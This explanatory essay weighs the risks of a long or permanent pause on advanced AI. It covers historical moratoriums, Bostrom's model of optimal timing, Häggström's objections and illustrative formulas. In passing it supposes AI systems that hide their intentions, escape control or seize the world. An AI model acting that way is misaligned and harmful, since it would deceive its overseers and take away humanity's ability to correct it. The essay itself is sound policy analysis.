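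Confidence that civilization could recover from a collapse is no reason to worry less about AI. The survivors Rodriguez describes would face hunger, cold and ruined cities, but nothing would be trying to stop them from rebuilding. If AI systems took control of the world and kept it, the remaining people could not simply start again with old textbooks and scrap metal.

### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

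Some moratoriums end quickly. Biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them within about two years, under new safety rules. In 2014 the American government paused funding for some experiments that might make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause three years later.

Other moratoriums never end. Many countries forbid cloning people or editing the genes of embryos that will become babies, and few plan to allow either. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors for what was supposed to be three months, but they never restarted. The country closed its last reactors in 2023. The government already had a plan to give up nuclear power before the accident, though, so the moratorium was not the only cause.

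In a debate about AI pauses in 2023, one critic used cases like these to argue that a pause could easily outlast its original purpose. The critic saw a 10 to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. That isn't the chance of a permanent ban, because restrictions without an end date can still end. But the critic gave good reasons to think that lifting them would be difficult:

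- Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, especially one that might hide its intentions. If the law demands proof, developers might fail to provide it for decades.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause. Developers could then build much more powerful systems as soon as it ended, and governments might be afraid to let them.
- People who want to protect their jobs, or who simply dislike AI, would join the original supporters and might want the ban to stay.

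In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adds that people often put off a frightening step when the time comes, like a swimmer who keeps delaying getting into cold water. The people in charge might also always be fairly young and healthy, with little to lose by waiting a few more decades, because new leaders would replace them as they grew old. Bostrom expects competition between countries to prevent endless delay, unless one country or international body controls the timing.

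#### Would a long ban need a police state?

The critic from 2023 thought that only a world government with extraordinary powers of surveillance could maintain a ban for more than a few decades. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, they could return to their old price within a decade. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, which suggests that a small, cheap machine might eventually match it. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. Governments can't agree to eliminate tax havens, even though hosting one is much less lucrative than breaking the ban could be.

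If that is right, the ban is more likely to fail than to last forever. One participant in the debate argued similarly that countries would almost certainly give up a pause rather than accept totalitarian rule. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 supports this, since it broke down in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The critic cites the moratorium as a temporary measure that became permanent, because a treaty followed in 1963, but that treaty still allowed underground tests.

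Another writer replied to the critic that a world without advanced AI would probably get by. In 1973, American officials expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s, because regulation helped make new plants too expensive. Limiting nuclear power in this way required neither a police state nor an economic collapse. People have similarly held back biological weapons, geoengineering and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The reply's strongest point is that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could regulate AI without watching every computer.

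Nuclear power is good evidence against the prediction that a pause would mean a police state, but it also supports the fear that a pause might last, because nobody planned the long gap in American reactor building. Nuclear power is also an easier case than AI, since utilities could burn coal and gas instead, and a power station, unlike an AI model, can't be stolen by copying a file. An AI treaty would face a problem more like that of the treaty against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union signed and then broke by secretly running a huge program to make them.

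Most of these cases lasted around 50 years, so they are some evidence about whether a ban could last a century but very little about whether one could last a thousand years. A ban can last that long only if each generation persuades the next to keep it.

### Would never building advanced AI be an existential catastrophe?

A permanent AI ban could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which includes never reaching technological maturity. If humanity can't reach maturity without superintelligence, such a ban would be one of the worst things that could happen. One critic of long pauses calls it paradoxical that people who care so much about humanity's long-term future would risk this outcome.

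The argument depends on whether human researchers could reach the same point without AI, only more slowly. A permanent AI ban would still leave them free to work on fusion power, medicine and space travel, so it is not the same as permanent stagnation. Even if they needed a thousand years, that is a short time compared with the future Bostrom has in mind.

However, if the population keeps falling, as in the models of Jones and Hanson, a ban on AI that lasted for centuries could turn into a general halt, because it would prevent AI from replacing the missing researchers. The ban would do much less harm if the population recovers.

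Some people expect a world without AI to go badly much sooner. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed in 2023 that without AI there was at least a 50% chance that, within a century, people would be dead or heading for severe economic and political decline. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first includes decline, which people can recover from, unlike extinction. The 50% figure is also far above Ord's estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics combined, though Ord counted only existential catastrophes.

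Few supporters of a pause want it to last forever. Scher and colleagues list conditions for ending the pause they propose. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban, seem to want superintelligence eventually. The permanent part of the Sanders–Casar bill is an exception, but a law in one country can't stop development everywhere.

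### The people who die waiting

Rebuilding everything a thousand years after a collapse does nothing for the people who died in it. The same is true of resuming AI development for people who die during a pause. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so a 20-year pause would cover more than 1.2 billion deaths at the current rate. Suppose superintelligence would have cured most diseases and stopped people from aging. If it arrives 20 years late, it will come too late for the people who died during the pause, even if it works perfectly.

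Whether this should decide the matter depends on how much weight we give future generations. In 2003, Bostrom calculated that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point, because the future might last billions of years and 10 million years is 1% of one billion. In his 2026 paper, he counts only people already alive and gets a very different answer.

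#### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

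(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. This depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, because (1 − *x*) × 60 has to be more than 40.

A choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Bostrom's next model therefore starts with a risk *p*₀ that falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety research advances. People die at a rate *m*₀ before superintelligence and at a much lower rate *m*₁ after it. The wait that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

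*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, it gives these waits:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
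| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

The waits are short partly because the model exaggerates how many people would die during them. It assumes that 1/40 of people, or 2.5%, die each year, but the actual number is about 62 million, less than 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom's figure gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it applies the same death rate every year, although most people alive today are young enough to wait a while. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate, which would rise slowly as today's people aged, lengthens the best wait from eight months to about ten years.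 That is still much shorter than a pause of many decades.

In the model, people who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with their lives, should wait longer, while those who expect life after superintelligence to be much better should usually wait less. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time, so an earlier date suits them better than healthy young people in rich countries.

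Bostrom also thinks that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Until someone builds a system with human-level abilities, safety researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it in their work. He therefore expects safety research to advance very quickly in the first weeks or months, stay fast for perhaps another year, and then slow down. In many versions of the model, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

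The recommendation assumes that burst of progress, and it requires companies to stop when releasing the system would be most profitable. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and because a dangerous model is harder to control once it exists. Amodei's position is between the two. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to study usefully, but that researchers can learn a great deal from current ones.

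#### Häggström's criticism

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is alarmed that Bostrom leaves future generations out of this calculation after doing so much to make people think about them. Bostrom says openly that he considers only existing people and that his results don't support any particular policy. Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom argue for speed while avoiding responsibility for the advice, and worries that policymakers will take the numbers literally.

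Another complaint is that the model treats a longer and healthier life as nearly the only thing people want. Many people also care about their grandchildren's grandchildren, or about humanity continuing. Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would be appalled to be asked what risk of everyone dying they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and wouldn't accept even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but it seems plausible.

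Ordinary risk aversion can't explain such a refusal. Bostrom accounts for it by valuing each extra year of life slightly less than the one before, using a typical figure from health economics. With that adjustment, people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, but the highest acceptable risk in his simplest model falls only from 97% to about 93%. Anyone who would refuse at 1% must doubt the 1,400 years or care about something the model leaves out.

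Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a strong objection to a company or government deciding alone, but a long pause also imposes a decision on people who never agreed to it, including those too old or ill to outlive it. A worldwide vote might well favor waiting, but those people would still lose just as much from the wait.

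### How likely would a permanent pause have to be?

We can compare the danger of AI with the danger of a pause that never ends. Suppose that all we care about is whether humanity keeps its long-term potential, and that a permanent halt to advanced AI counts as a total loss. Let

- *a* be the risk of an AI catastrophe without a pause;
- *b* be the risk of an AI catastrophe if there is a pause and it ends;
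- *h* be the yearly risk of losing humanity's potential in some other way;
- *T* be the length of the pause in years;
- *q* be the chance that the pause never ends.

Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 1 − *a*. With one, the pause has to end, humanity has to get through it, and AI then has to go well. The pause is better if

(1 − *q*)(1 − *h*)^*T* (1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*.

Suppose AI poses a 20% risk that a 20-year pause would cut to 10%, and other permanent risks total 0.1% a year. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The chance of avoiding the other risks for 20 years is 0.999^20, or about 98%. If *q* is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, the chance of a good outcome is (1 − *q*) × 0.98 × 0.9 with a pause and 0.8 without one. On these numbers, the pause is worthwhile if *q* is below about 9%, or 1 in 11.

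The next table changes the inputs and keeps the rest as they were.

| Change | Highest acceptable chance that the pause never ends |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| AI risk falls only to 15% | 4% |
| AI risk falls from 50% to 25% | 32% |
| AI risk falls from 5% to 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Other risks are 0.01% a year | 11% |
| Other risks are 0.7% a year | Zero: the pause is worse even if it is certain to end |
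| The pause lasts 100 years | 2% |

How dangerous AI is and how much a pause would help matter more than the other risks, unless those risks are very high. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe should accept hardly any chance of a permanent ban, while someone who thinks the chance is 50% could accept a large chance of one. The figure of 0.7% a year is roughly what Alexander's 50% per century would imply if all of the loss were permanent and the risk were spread evenly over time. He expected most of the decline to take generations, so 0.7% a year would be much too high for the next 20 years.

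#### If a permanent halt keeps some of its value

Treating a permanent halt as a total loss is extreme. People in such a world could still live good lives for a very long time. Let *v* be the value of a future without advanced AI, as a fraction of the value of one in which AI goes well. That world would never face the risk *b*, because nobody would build the AI, so the condition becomes

(1 − *h*)^*T* [(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) + *qv*] > 1 − *a*.

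| Value of a permanent halt (*v*) | Highest acceptable chance that the pause never ends |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 82% or more | Any |

If a future without advanced AI is worth more than about 82% of one with it, the pause is better even if it is certain to be permanent. But a ban that needed a brutal world government could be worse than no future at all, which would make *v* negative. If *v* is −50%, the acceptable chance of the pause becoming permanent falls to 6%. The disagreement about police states therefore affects both how likely a permanent ban is and how bad it would be.

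#### A pause with no fixed end

A real pause might neither end after exactly 20 years nor last forever. Suppose it has the same chance of ending every year and lasts *L* years on average. By the same reasoning as in Rodriguez's race against natural extinction, the chance that it ends before some other permanent disaster is 1/(1 + *hL*), where *h* is the yearly risk of such a disaster. If the pause cuts AI risk from 20% to 10% and the other risks are 0.1% a year, it is worthwhile when *L* is less than 125 years. If the other risks are 0.01% a year, the limit on *L* is 1,250 years.

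Those figures leave out everyone who would die during the wait. If we count only people alive today and use Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, a pause that halved the AI risk from 20% to 10% would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about five years. With the actual death rate, the limit is roughly 15 years. The 20-year pause in the main example would therefore not be worthwhile for people alive today, even if it were certain to end, although it easily would be if we counted future generations. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of long pauses is about whether to count those generations.

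#### Which pauses are most likely to last too long?

Bostrom expects the chance of a pause becoming permanent to depend on who imposes it and whom it covers. If the leading company holds back a finished system, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from widespread hostility to AI rather than a technical judgment. A worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country.

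The pauses least likely to last too long are also likely to end too soon. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, has dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and says that if they don't, their appeal was only a way to get favorable regulation.

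A pause could also make AI more dangerous, in which case *b* would be higher than *a* and no value of *q* would justify the pause. Bostrom suggests several ways this could happen. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military programs. If chips kept improving, the first systems after the pause might advance too fast for anyone to control. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could make people unwilling to stop again when it mattered. The treaty's monitoring and research ban are meant to prevent some of these problems, but they would also make it possible to keep the pause in place for too long.

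A long treaty therefore has to reduce AI risk much more than a short slowdown does to be worthwhile. Suppose the risk is 20% without either. A two-year slowdown that is certain to end would only have to lower it to 19.8% to be worthwhile for humanity's long-term future. A 30-year treaty with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would have to lower it to about 13%.
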